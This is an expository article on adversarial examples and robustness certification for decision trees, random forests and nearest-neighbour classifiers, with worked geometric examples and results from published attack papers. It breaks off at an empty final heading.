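# Attacking and certifying decision trees and random forests with methods from nearest-neighbour classifiers

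## The smallest change that alters a prediction

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial example is an input that is close to a given one but that the classifier labels differently. According to NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, two groups demonstrated such inputs in 2004 for the linear classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two other groups independently found an effective way to generate them for neural networks. Most research since then has dealt with neural networks, where a change to an image that no person would notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one.

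Simpler and older classifiers have the same weakness. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) compared several kinds of model on handwritten digit recognition. Altering a prediction took a smaller change for the collections of decision trees than for any other model, including a three-layer neural network. Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour rules are easier to reason about than a neural network because each divides the input space into cells and gives a single answer throughout each cell. The smallest change that alters a prediction is therefore the distance to the nearest cell with a different answer.

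### The classifiers

An input is a list of d numbers, called features, so it is a point in d-dimensional space. The k-nearest-neighbour rule, or k-NN, has no training phase. It stores labelled examples, measures the distance from a new input to each one, and outputs the most common label among the k closest. Suppose k is 1 and the two stored examples are (4, 2), labelled −, and (4, 8), labelled +. The input (4, 4) is 2 away from the − example and 4 away from the + example, so its label is −. If its second feature rises past 5, the halfway point, the label becomes +.

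A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed threshold and passes the input to the left child if the feature is at or below the threshold, and to the right child otherwise. The input ends at a leaf, whose label is the prediction. Some trees instead test a weighted combination of several features at one node. Kantchelian and colleagues exclude these "oblique" trees because collections of trees seldom contain them.

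Small variations in the training data can produce a completely different decision tree, according to *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the Python library scikit-learn. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, addressed this by growing many trees, each of which votes for a class, and predicting the class with the most votes. He trained each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set, which leaves out about a third of the examples. At each node, he considered only a small random group of features for the test. On a dataset of letters, the individual trees misclassified 19.8% of inputs and the forest 3.5%.

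Some software instead averages the class probabilities that the trees assign, as scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods* describes. This matters to an attacker because one confident tree can outweigh two that lean slightly the other way. If three trees give the class + probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, a vote goes to − by two to one, but the average is about 0.57, so the forest predicts +.

Gradient-boosted trees are the other common way of combining trees. In *Greedy Function Approximation*, Friedman (1999) started from a constant guess and added trees one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the sum of the earlier ones. Each tree contributes the fixed number on the leaf that the input reaches, and with two classes the sign of the total decides the label. The word "gradient" refers to training, which follows the slope of the error as the predictions change, but the finished model is a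 sum of step functions and therefore a step function itself.

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are both called tree ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues describe both with one formula, which adds up one number from each tree and chooses the label by whether the total exceeds a threshold. A two-class forest that votes fits the formula if each leaf holds +1 or −1.

### Distance and the robustness radius

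Three norms are commonly used to measure how close two inputs are. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in all the features. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the inputs, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any one feature. For the same change, the ℓ∞ norm is at most the ℓ2 norm, which is at most the ℓ1 norm.

The choice of norm determines which changes to an input count as small. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, minimising ℓ1 favours changes concentrated in a few features, minimising ℓ2 favours small but less concentrated changes, and minimising ℓ∞ favours a change spread evenly over all the features, each moving as little as possible. Distances also depend on how the features are scaled. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) rescaled every feature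 to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 allows each feature to move by up to a tenth of its range. ℓ∞ is useless when all the features are yes-or-no, because any two different inputs are then 1 apart.

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier f gives to an input x. Yang and colleagues define the robustness radius of f at x as the length of the smallest change that alters this label:

ρ(f, x) = min ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

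In the example with two stored points, the radius at (4, 4) is 1 in all three norms, because the smallest change that produces the other label alters only one feature.

The definition compares f(x′) with f(x) and does not use the true label of x. An input that the classifier already gets wrong therefore also has a radius, though a large one is hardly desirable. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by measuring only test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The definition also accepts a change to any other label, so an attacker who wants a particular label may have to move further from x.

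### Three trees that vote

A forest small enough to check by hand shows most of what makes the radius hard to compute. It has two features, x1 and x2, and three trees with a single test each:

- T1 votes + if x1 > 5, and − otherwise.
- T2 votes + if x1 ≤ 3, and − otherwise.
- T3 votes + if x2 > 6, and − otherwise.

The input is x = (4, 4). All three trees vote −, so at least two votes must change before the forest's answer does.

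| Input | T1 | T2 | T3 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | − | − | − | − |
| (5.1, 4) | + | − | − | − |
| (3, 4) | − | + | − | − |
| (4, 6.1) | − | − | + | − |
| (5.1, 6.1) | + | − | + | + |
| (3, 6.1) | − | + | + | + |

The nearest thresholds are those of T1 and T2, each at a distance of 1. Crossing one changes a single vote, which is not enough to change the prediction. Crossing both is impossible, since x1 cannot be both above 5 and at most 3. T3 must therefore be one of the two trees whose votes change, which requires x2 to rise by 2. The other can be T1 or T2, and either requires x1 to move by 1. The smallest change that alters the prediction moves x1 by 1 and x2 by 2, so the radius is 2 in ℓ∞, 1 + 2 = 3 in ℓ1, and √(1 + 4) = √5, or about 2.24, in ℓ2.

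At x2 = 6 exactly, T3 still votes −, so an adversarial example has to lie slightly above 6, at 6.1 or 6.001. The radius is the limit of the distance to such points as x2 approaches 6. Strictly, "min" in the definition should be "infimum", but the difference has no practical importance.

### Bounds from above and from below

An attack is a procedure that finds an adversarial example. The distance to that example is an upper bound on the radius, because the closest adversarial example can't be further away. Suppose an attack on the three trees tries the point (7, 7). T1 and T3 vote + there, so the label changes and the ℓ∞ radius is at most 3. A better attack might find (5.1, 6.1) and lower the bound to 2.1.

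How tight the bound is depends on the attack. Yang and colleagues ran several attacks on a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier for the Australian dataset. One attack, which moves the input straight towards the closest example with a different label, needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.442, but the true average radius was 0.151. Using only that attack would have made the classifier seem almost three times as robust as it was. An attack that finds no change that alters the prediction is even weaker evidence of robustness, since a better search might find one.

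A certificate is a proved lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For the three trees, a crude certificate is easy to obtain. No tree changes its vote until some feature has moved by at least 1, so the ℓ∞ radius is at least 1. Raising this bound to 2 requires using the fact that T1 and T2 exclude each other. A proof that treats each tree separately cannot use this fact and gives a bound of 1, which is correct but loose, since the true radius is 2.

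Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, treat certification as the yes-or-no question of whether any input within distance ε of x gets a different label. If the answer is no, ε is a certified distance. Repeating the test in a binary search over ε gives an increasingly close estimate of the radius. An approximate method may also return "unknown", but the largest ε for which it returns "no" is still a lower bound on the radius. A whole classifier can be scored by its verified accuracy at ε, which is the share of test inputs for which the answer is no.

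If an attack always returns the closest adversarial example, the two bounds meet. Yang and colleagues point out that such an optimal attack certifies the radius, since the distance to its output is ρ(f, x) and no adversarial example is closer. Anyone can confirm the upper bound by running the classifier on the returned point, but confirming the lower bound also requires a proof that the search missed nothing. A complete search is usually infeasible for a large forest, so the practical choice is often between an attack without a guarantee and a certified radius smaller than the true one.

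### What the attacker knows

NIST distinguishes attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including its structure and training data. A black-box attack assumes little or no knowledge, and typically the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers. In some black-box attacks the attacker also sees a confidence score with each answer, while in decision-based attacks the attacker sees only the label. White-box access is a strong assumption about a real adversary, but the main reason for studying it, according to NIST, is to test a system against the worst case. A certificate also has to hold in the worst case.

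For k-NN, the stored examples are the model, so full knowledge of the classifier includes its training data. Someone can know every threshold and leaf label in a decision tree without having seen any training examples, so an attack that also needs those examples requires more than knowledge of the model.

The standard white-box attacks on neural networks follow a gradient. A network's output varies continuously with its input, so an attacker can compute which small change to each feature would raise the error fastest, take a step in that direction, and repeat. This fails on a step function. Moving the input of the three-tree forest from (4, 4) to (4.5, 4.5) changes no votes, and neither does any other move of less than 1. The slope is zero inside a cell and undefined on its edge, so it never points towards the nearest + region. Estimating the slope from confidence scores does not help, because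 they are also constant within a cell. An attacker can instead replace the classifier with a smooth imitation and follow its gradient. Yang and colleagues included such an attack on k-NN among their baselines, and on the Australian data with k = 1 it needed an average change of 0.379, two and a half times the true radius.

Decision-based attacks don't need the classifier's gradient, so they can run on trees. They start from an input with the wrong label and move along the decision boundary, keeping changes that bring them closer to x. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, use an ensemble of three trees to show how this search can get stuck. The ensemble's boundary is a staircase of right-angled corners, and reaching a better corner can require moving away from x first. An attack that accepts only improvements can't make that move. Decision-based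 attacks also don't use the trees' thresholds, which a white-box attacker could read directly from the model.

### Two papers behind the comparison

Until 2020 researchers had mostly built separate attacks for nearest-neighbour rules and for trees. Yang and colleagues treated k-NN, decision trees and random forests together because all three divide the input space into convex regions with one label each, and they designed a single attack that looks for the closest region with a different label. In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021) attacked k-NN alone. Their algorithm, GeoAdEx, searches outward from the input through neighbouring cells until it reaches one with a different label. They measured distance in ℓ2, whereas Yang and colleagues reported results in ℓ∞, so the figures in the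 two papers are not directly comparable. They remark that the method could extend to "other space-partitioning classifiers such as decision trees and random forests", but they do not say how, and their experiments cover only nearest neighbours.

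## How each classifier divides the input space

Nearest-neighbour rules and trees divide the input space differently, but both fit one definition. Yang and colleagues call a classifier (s, m)-decomposable if the space splits into s convex polyhedra, each with at most m linear constraints, and the classifier gives every point in a polyhedron the same label. A linear constraint requires a weighted sum of the features to be at most some number, as in 2x1 + x2 ≤ 7. The points that satisfy it form a half-space, which is the region on one side of a flat boundary, and a polyhedron is the overlap of several half-spaces. It is convex because the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

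For an attacker, s is the number of regions that may need checking, and m says how complicated each of them is.

### Voronoi cells

Suppose a 1-NN rule stores n points and chooses neighbours by ℓ2 distance. The Voronoi cell of a stored point s contains every input x that is at least as close to s as to any other stored point t. For a single t this means

‖x − s‖² ≤ ‖x − t‖²

When the squares are multiplied out, ‖x‖² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

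⟨t − s, x⟩ ≤ ½(‖t‖² − ‖s‖²)

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the sum of the products of matching features. The constraint is linear, and its boundary lies halfway between s and t. For the stored points (4, 2) and (4, 8), it is 6x2 ≤ 30, or x2 ≤ 5, which is the halfway line found earlier. Each cell has one such constraint for each of the other n − 1 stored points, so 1-NN is (n, n − 1)-decomposable.

The cancellation depends on choosing neighbours by ℓ2 distance. With ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance, the cells need not be convex. The attack can be measured in a different norm, and Yang and colleagues combine ℓ2 neighbours with ℓ∞ attacks.

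With k neighbours, the label depends on which k stored points are closest, so there is one cell for each set of k points. An input belongs to a set's cell if each of the k points is at least as close to it as each of the n − k others, which takes k(n − k) constraints. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k points from n, and so C(n, k) cells. With 1,000 stored points and k = 3, there are 166,167,000 cells with 2,991 constraints each.

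Many of these cells are empty. *On the Structure of Higher Order Voronoi Cells* (Martínez-Legaz, Roshchina and Todorov, 2018) gives an example with the points (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) and k = 2. No input has the two outer points as its nearest pair. Such an input would need x1 ≤ −½ to be at least as close to the left point as to the middle one, and x1 ≥ ½ to be at least as close to the right point as to the middle one. In general, the cell of a set of k points is non-empty exactly when some ball contains all k points and has no other stored point in its interior. The centre of that ball belongs to the cell.

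A cell can also be a single point. If the stored points are the corners of a square, two opposite corners are the nearest pair only at the centre, where all four corners are equally close.

How far C(n, k) overstates the actual number of cells depends on where the points lie. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Geometry on the Proof Complexity* (2020) proves that the number of non-empty cells grows at most linearly with the number of points if they are placed at random, but at least quadratically for some arrangements. For k = 3, C(n, k) grows with the cube of n, so it is a very loose bound for random points.

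Writing down a cell's constraints takes much less computation than listing its corners. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) states that computing the full Voronoi diagram of n points with d features takes n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉ steps, up to a constant factor, where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. For 1,000 points with 25 features, the second term is 10^39, but the constraints of all 1,000 cells number fewer than a million. The Delaunay triangulation, which joins stored points whose cells touch, can grow just as fast, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell avoid it in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018).

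### The box of a leaf

A leaf of a decision tree covers every input that gets the same results in the tests on the way down. Chen and colleagues compute this region by starting at the root with the whole space, which is an interval from −∞ to ∞ for each feature. A test x1 ≤ 5 alters only the interval for x1. The left child keeps the part up to 5, and the right child keeps the part above 5. By the time the path reaches a leaf, the region is a box

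(l1, r1] × (l2, r2] × … × (ld, rd]

where the round bracket excludes the lower end of each interval and the square bracket includes the upper end.

A tree with L leaves and depth D, meaning at most D tests on any path, is (L, D)-decomposable. Repeated tests of one feature merge into a single interval, so a box never needs more than 2d constraints, however deep the tree. A shallow tree needs far fewer. In a tree of depth 8 that classifies 784-pixel images, each leaf restricts at most 8 pixels. By contrast, the constraints of a Voronoi cell usually involve every feature.

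### Measuring the distance to a cell

Finding the point of a Voronoi cell closest to x is an optimisation problem, because the cell's constraints involve several features at once. For ℓ∞, Yang and colleagues add a variable t and minimise it over points z in the cell, with the constraint that no feature of z differs from the same feature of x by more than t. This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear, with d + 1 variables and m + 2d constraints. For ℓ1, each feature gets its own limit and the program minimises the sum of the limits. For ℓ2, the objective contains squares, so the problem is a quadratic program.

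Even a single constraint shows how the features interact. Suppose the stored points are (0, 0) and (2, 4), and the input is x = (0, 0). The cell of (2, 4) begins at the line x1 + 2x2 = 5. The closest point to x on this line is (1, 2) in ℓ2, at a distance of about 2.24. In ℓ1 it is (0, 2.5), at a distance of 2.5, because x2 has twice the weight of x1 in the constraint, so the shortest route changes only x2. In ℓ∞ it is (5/3, 5/3), at a distance of about 1.67. A real cell has hundreds or thousands of constraints, and according to *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), solving many such quadratic programs in high dimension takes too much computation for real datasets.

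The distance to a box needs no optimisation. Chen and colleagues compute a gap for each feature j:

- If xj lies in (lj, rj], the gap is 0.
- If xj > rj, the gap is xj − rj.
- If xj ≤ lj, the gap is lj − xj.

The distance to the box is the norm of the list of gaps. Each interval restricts only one feature, so each feature can move to the nearest value in its interval without pushing another out. No point in the box has a smaller change in any feature, so the resulting point is closest in all three norms. The calculation takes O(d) time, where d is the number of features.

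### Leaf tuples

In a tree ensemble, the label depends on the leaf that the input reaches in each tree. A leaf tuple is a choice of one leaf per tree, and its region is the set of inputs that reach all of those leaves. Every tree's output is fixed within this region, so the label is constant there whether the ensemble votes, averages or adds. If each of the T trees has at most L leaves and depth at most D, there are at most L^T regions, each defined by at most TD constraints, so the ensemble is (L^T, TD)-decomposable.

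The region is the overlap of T boxes, so it is also a box. For each feature, its interval runs from the largest lower end to the smallest upper end among those boxes. This reduces the TD constraints to at most 2d, and the distance to the region can still be computed one feature at a time. If the largest lower end is not below the smallest upper end for some feature, the region is empty and no input reaches that tuple.

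The forest has three voting trees with two leaves each, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaf tuples. T1 votes + if x1 > 5, T2 votes + if x1 ≤ 3, and T3 votes + if x2 > 6. The distances below are from x = (4, 4).

| T1, T2, T3 | x1 | x2 | Forest | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −, −, − | (3, 5] | up to 6 | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +, −, − | above 5 | up to 6 | − | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −, +, − | up to 3 | up to 6 | − | 1 | 1 | 1 |
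| −, −, + | (3, 5] | above 6 | − | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| +, −, + | above 5 | above 6 | + | 2 | 3 | 2.24 |
| −, +, + | up to 3 | above 6 | + | 2 | 3 | 2.24 |
| +, +, − | empty | up to 6 | (+) | none | none | none |
| +, +, + | empty | above 6 | (+) | none | none | none |

Six tuples are real cells, and two of those are adversarial. The two adversarial cells are equally far from x, and their distances are the radii found earlier. The union of the four − cells is not convex, because the forest classifies (4, 7) and (1, 5.8) as − but their midpoint, (2.5, 6.4), as +. An attacker who wants convex regions therefore has to treat the cells separately, even where neighbours share a label.

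The earlier crude certificate is 1 because of the empty tuple +, +, −, whose leaves are each within distance 1 of x in ℓ∞.

Larger forests have many more empty tuples. Yang and colleagues found that most potential regions were empty in random forests trained on real datasets, and they call searching all of them wasteful.

### Boxes that overlap in pairs

Chen and colleagues prove that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all the boxes share a common region.

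The proof starts with intervals on one feature, where l is the largest lower end and r is the smallest upper end. The intervals with these ends overlap, so l is less than r. Every interval begins at or below l and ends at or above r, so all of them contain (l, r]. For boxes with several features, applying the same argument to each feature gives intervals that form a box inside every box in the collection.

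This does not hold for convex sets in general. Consider the half-planes x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ 1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The first two share the point (1, 1), the first and third share (1, 0), and the second and third share (0, 1). No point lies in all three, because the first two together require x1 + x2 ≥ 2, while the third requires x1 + x2 ≤ 1.

By this property, a leaf tuple in a tree ensemble is valid if every two of its leaves overlap. In the forest of three trees, one leaf of T1 does not overlap one leaf of T2, which rules out both empty tuples, whichever leaf of T3 they include. Chen and colleagues base their certificates on this pairwise test.

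### The grid of thresholds

L^T can far exceed the number of cells that exist. Collect all the thresholds that any tree applies to feature j, and let qj be the number of different values. They cut the feature's axis into qj + 1 intervals. Combining the intervals of all the features gives a grid of

(q1 + 1) × (q2 + 1) × … × (qd + 1)

boxes. No test in any tree changes its result inside a grid box, so every grid box belongs to exactly one leaf tuple. The number of non-empty tuples is therefore at most the number of grid boxes.

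The three voting trees have two thresholds on x1 and one on x2, so the grid has 3 × 2 = 6 boxes, and each box matches one real cell. Sometimes a cell covers several grid boxes. For example, if a tree tests x1 ≤ 5 and then x2 ≤ 6 only on the left branch, it has three leaves, and the right leaf covers two of the four grid boxes.

The grid helps more when there are fewer features. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has 32^100 leaf tuples, about 10^150. Each tree has 31 thresholds, so the forest has at most 3,100 distinct thresholds. With two features, the grid has at most about 2.4 million boxes, which a computer can check one by one. With 25 features, the limit is about 10^52 boxes. With 784 features, it exceeds 10^500, so the number of leaf tuples is the smaller limit.

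Chen and colleagues obtain a similar result from graph theory. In the notation used here, the number of valid tuples is at most on the order of the smaller of L^T and (2TL)^d. This bound also becomes very large when there are many trees and many features, so exact attacks on forests are slow.

### Ties, shared thresholds and slanted cuts

Boxes exclude their lower ends, so the distance formula may give a point just outside the box, as in the earlier example at x2 = 6. A linear program can also return such a point because it cannot express "strictly greater than". The attacker must add a small margin and run the classifier to confirm the label.

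An input that sits exactly on a threshold can have a radius of zero. At (5, 7), only T3 votes +, so the forest predicts −. Any increase in x1, however small, adds T1's vote and changes the prediction. Software also differs in how it treats such inputs. Chen and colleagues send a value equal to the threshold to the left child, but *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015) describes a version of the algorithm that sends it to the right. Ties also occur on the boundaries between neighbouring Voronoi cells, where the classifier needs a rule for choosing between equally close points.

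Several trees may use the same threshold, which Zhang and colleagues consider likely when the features come from whole numbers, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. An input that crosses a shared threshold changes leaves in all those trees at once, so an attack that alters one leaf at a time can get stuck. Zhang and colleagues therefore let their attack change several leaves together when crossing one shared threshold causes the changes.

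Shared thresholds also reduce the number of cells. If T2 voted + for x1 ≤ 5 instead of x1 ≤ 3, exactly one of T1 and T2 would vote + for any input, so T3 would always decide the result. Four of the eight tuples would be empty, and the radius at (4, 4) would be 2 in every norm.

Yang and colleagues include trees that test weighted combinations of features in their definition and prove the (L^T, TD) count for them too. But the leaves of these trees are general polyhedra, which makes the ensembles geometrically more like k-NN than like ordinary forests. The three half-planes in the counterexample above could each be a leaf of such a tree, and they would form an empty leaf tuple even though every two of them overlap. Measuring the distance to a cell again requires a linear or quadratic program, and the thresholds no longer form a grid.

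### Where the boundaries come from

The boundaries between Voronoi cells depend only on the positions of the training points. If a training point gets a different label, its cell changes label but keeps its shape. A tree's thresholds also depend on the labels, because training selects thresholds that separate the classes.

Biau and Scornet describe the usual splitting criterion for two classes. If a share p of the training examples at a node have the label +, its impurity is proportional to p(1 − p), which is zero when all the labels agree and largest when they are evenly split. The training algorithm tests the possible thresholds, each midway between two consecutive values in the data, and keeps the one that lowers the impurity most, weighting each child node by its number of examples.

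Suppose four training examples have a single feature, with values 1, 2, 7 and 8 and labels −, −, + and +. The possible thresholds are 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5. The quantity p(1 − p) starts at 0.25. A cut at 4.5 reduces it to zero, while a cut at 1.5 or 7.5 reduces it by only about 0.083. The tree therefore cuts at 4.5 and stops, since both leaves are pure. The 1-NN cells have boundaries at all three thresholds, although the label changes only at 4.5. If the example at 2 were labelled + instead, the tree would cut at 1.5, but the 1-NN cell boundaries would not move.

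Each Voronoi cell of a 1-NN rule contains the training point that defines it, so an attacker with the training set can locate every cell. But a forest trained on n points may have far more than n cells. Those points can occupy at most n of the cells, so many may contain no training point.

### Forests as adaptive nearest-neighbour rules

A random forest can nevertheless be seen as an unusual kind of nearest-neighbour rule. *Random forests and adaptive nearest neighbors* (Lin and Jeon, 2006) introduced the potential nearest neighbour. A training point is a k-potential nearest neighbour of x if fewer than k other training points lie in the box that has the two points at opposite corners. According to *Multivariate Gaussian Approximation for Random Forest via Region-based Stabilization* (2024), this is equivalent to the point being among the k closest to x under some monotone metric, roughly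 a distance that grows when the gaps in the features grow.

The connection is easiest to see in a forest whose trees all use the full training set and split until each leaf holds one training point. In each tree, x falls in a leaf with one training point, and that leaf contains the whole axis-aligned box with the two points at opposite corners. The box therefore holds no other training point, which makes the one in the leaf a 1-potential nearest neighbour of x. Every tree votes for the label of such a neighbour, however the splits are chosen, as Biau and Scornet point out. A training point's weight in the forest's vote is the fraction of trees that put it in the same leaf as x.

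Ordinary forests resample the data, which complicates the weights. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) constructs weights that account for this, so that a weighted vote of the training points reproduces the forest's predictions for inputs not used to grow the trees. On 19 datasets, the vote and the forest had almost identical error rates, and the remaining differences came from random tie-breaking. *The Generalized Proximity Forest* (2025) extends the construction to forests that classify time series. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) applies the general view to boosting as well, and treats the ensembles as nearest-neighbour methods that learn their distances from the training data.

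This equivalence does not turn an attack on k-NN into an attack on forests. The k-NN rule uses the same distance everywhere, so comparing two stored points produces one flat boundary across the whole space. In a forest, the weights depend on which leaves x reaches, so they are constant within the box of a leaf tuple and can jump at its edges. An attacker who wants to know where the weights change still has to study the leaf tuples. Biau and Scornet also warn that the similarity measure behind the weights is difficult to analyse because it depends strongly on the data when training uses the usual splitting criterion.

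Potential nearest neighbours also don't have to be near x in any of the three norms, and there can be many of them. Biau and Devroye (2010) give a formula for the number of potential nearest neighbours when the points are spread uniformly over a cube. For an input at a corner, the leading term is (log n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!, which is about 300 with 10,000 points and five features.

When a forest uses the full training set and has one training point per leaf, it gives an input the label shared by all the input's 1-potential nearest neighbours, if they share one, wherever its thresholds lie. An adversarial example must therefore have at least one potential neighbour with a label other than the correct one. This condition rules out very little when an input has hundreds of potential neighbours.

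## Checking every cell: exact attacks on one neighbour and one tree

An attacker can find the nearest cell with a different answer by measuring the distance to every such cell. This takes far too long for a large forest, but it is feasible for a 1-NN rule, which has only one cell per stored point, and for a decision tree, which has only one per leaf. The smallest distance is the exact robustness radius.

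### The region-based attack

Yang and colleagues write the search as one minimisation inside another. If the cells are P1, …, Ps and the classifier gives the label yi throughout Pi, the exact region-based attack computes

min over all i with yi ≠ f(x) of ( min over all z in Pi of ‖x − z‖ )

The inner minimum is the distance from x to one adversarial cell. The outer minimum selects the nearest of these cells, and the attack returns the point in that cell closest to x.

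Each inner problem is a convex program, so a point that no small move can improve is the best solution overall, and standard solvers can find it easily. The union of the adversarial cells is rarely convex, so a solver that searched them all at once could stop at the nearest point of one cell and miss a closer point in another. The attack avoids this by searching the cells one at a time.

For ℓ∞ the inner problem is the linear program described earlier, which in symbols is

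minimise t subject to z in Pi and −t ≤ zj − xj ≤ t for every feature j

Suppose a 1-NN rule stores (4, 0) and (−2, 2) with the label − and (4, 2) with the label +. The input x = (0, 0) is closest to (−2, 2), so its label is −. The only adversarial cell belongs to (4, 2). Its halfway boundaries with (4, 0) and (−2, 2) are the lines z2 = 1 and z1 = 1, respectively, so the cell consists of all points with z1 ≥ 1 and z2 ≥ 1. The smallest t the program can reach is 1, at z = (1, 1), so the ℓ∞ radius is 1.

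Yang and colleagues prove that the attack always returns a closest adversarial example and that it takes s · poly(m, d) time in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, where poly(m, d) is a polynomial in the number of constraints per cell and the number of features. The cells cover the input space, so any adversarial example lies in one of them. All points in a cell have the same label, so that whole cell is adversarial and the attack has measured the distance to it. The attack's answer is therefore at least as close as any point in that cell. The time bound holds because there are at most s inner problems, and standard methods solve each one in polynomial time.

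An attacker who wants a particular label can search only the cells with that label, which may be much faster.

The attack is practical only if s is small. Yang and colleagues found that a single inner problem takes little time and that the total running time depends mainly on the number of cells. They therefore ran the exact attack on 1-NN and single trees, but not on 3-NN or forests.

### Why a straight line is not enough

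A simpler attack on 1-NN moves the input straight toward the nearest stored point with a different label. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, by Wang and colleagues, an earlier paper claimed that the smallest change that alters the prediction always lies on a line from the input to some stored point of another class.

The example above disproves this. The line from (0, 0) to (4, 2) enters the + cell at (2, 1), which is 2.24 away in ℓ2, but the corner (1, 1) is only 1.41 away. In ℓ∞ the distances are 2 and 1.

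The straight line can be longer than necessary by any factor. If we remove the point (−2, 2) and move the other two to (100, 0) and (100, 2), the boundary is still x2 = 1, so raising x2 by 1 is enough. The straight line reaches the boundary only at (50, 1), a distance of about 50. The label depends on which stored point is closer, and most of the movement along this line brings the input closer to both.

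Moving directly to the nearest halfway boundary can also fail. In the original example, the closest point on the boundary between (4, 0) and (4, 2) is (0, 1). But (0, 1) is closer to (−2, 2) than to either, so its label is still −. The solution is where two boundaries intersect. Wang and colleagues point out that there can be exponentially many intersections, so listing them is impractical. A quadratic program accounts for all the boundaries without listing their intersections.

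### Quadratic programs for one neighbour

Wang and colleagues solve one program for each stored point s whose label differs from that of x. It finds the shortest change δ that makes the input at least as close to s as to every stored point t with the label of x:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to ‖x + δ − s‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − t‖² for every such t

These constraints usually describe a region larger than the Voronoi cell of s, because they ignore the other stored points whose labels differ from that of x. If one of those points is closer to the input than s is, the input still gets a different label from x. The smallest solution across the programs is therefore still the radius, even though the programs have fewer constraints.

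Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, use a similar shortcut for a different purpose, which is to train neural networks on altered versions of each training example that stay inside its Voronoi cell. They ignore constraints from examples of the same class and keep only those from the ten nearest examples in each of the other classes, since very few examples shape any one cell.

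The number of programs is a bigger problem. For any given test image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, about 54,000 training images have a different label. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve one program with 6,000 stored points. At that rate, 54,000 programs would take more than twelve days for one test digit.

They avoid most of this work by sorting and screening. First they sort the stored points of other classes by their distance from x and solve the program for the closest one. This gives an adversarial example at some distance r. For each later point s, they check whether its region could contain anything closer than r. To reach the region, x must cross the halfway boundary between s and every stored point t with the label of x. If s is further from x than t is, the distance to this boundary is

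(‖x − s‖² − ‖x − t‖²) / (2‖s − t‖)

If the distance exceeds r for even one t, the program for s cannot improve the answer, so the attack skips it. Suppose the earlier example also has a + point at (10, 0). The program for (4, 2) gives r = 1.41. For s = (10, 0) and t = (4, 0), the distance is (100 − 16)/12 = 7, so the attack skips (10, 0).

On MNIST, Wang and colleagues checked eight points t for each s. With both sorting and screening, the attack had to solve an average of 2.53 programs per digit. With screening alone, it had to solve 25.49, and the mean running time rose from 8.3 to 36.7 seconds per digit, because the attack took longer to find a small r and could therefore skip fewer points.

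They also wrote a faster solver for the remaining programs. It works on the dual problem, which has one variable per constraint. The solver starts every variable at zero and adjusts one at a time, which is fast because only a few constraints affect the solution. In a sample of 100 MNIST programs, about 50 of the 7,600 variables were non-zero at the end, on average, so the closest adversarial point was typically where dozens of halfway boundaries meet. The dual problem also gives lower bounds on the radius for larger k.

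The table shows their results for 100 correctly classified MNIST digits.

| Attack on 1-NN | Mean ℓ2 change | Time for all 100 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.491 | 178 s |
| First program only | 1.530 | 44 s |
| First ten programs | 1.491 | 108 s |
| Straight line to a nearby point | 1.851 | 145 s |
| Best of ten straight lines | 1.755 | 512 s |
| Gradient attack on a smooth imitation | 1.616 | 164 s |

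The straight-line attack needed changes 24% larger than the exact attack did, and trying ten lines helped only a little. Solving the first program alone almost matched the exact result, so the closest stored point of another class usually has the nearest or nearly nearest region. The smooth imitation comes from *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), which replaced the single nearest neighbour with a weighted average over all the stored points.

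The general region-based attack is much slower without these shortcuts. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner ran the code of Yang and colleagues on images of the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 training images of each. The exact attack took about 30 hours, while their own gradient-based attack took five minutes but needed changes 11% larger. These running times are only roughly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who used different computers and data.

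An exact attack can also measure how often a classifier fails under changes of a given size. Wang and colleagues did this with linear programs for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST. The 1-NN rule misclassified 3.41% of unaltered test digits and exactly 27.06% under attack. A small convolutional neural network had an ordinary error of only 1.07%, but an attack raised it to 81.68%. The verification method they used for the network could not certify any digits, so its true error under attack is between 81.68% and 100%. They don't conclude that 1-NN is the better classifier, because its ordinary error is too high on more complex images.

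### The nearest leaf of a tree

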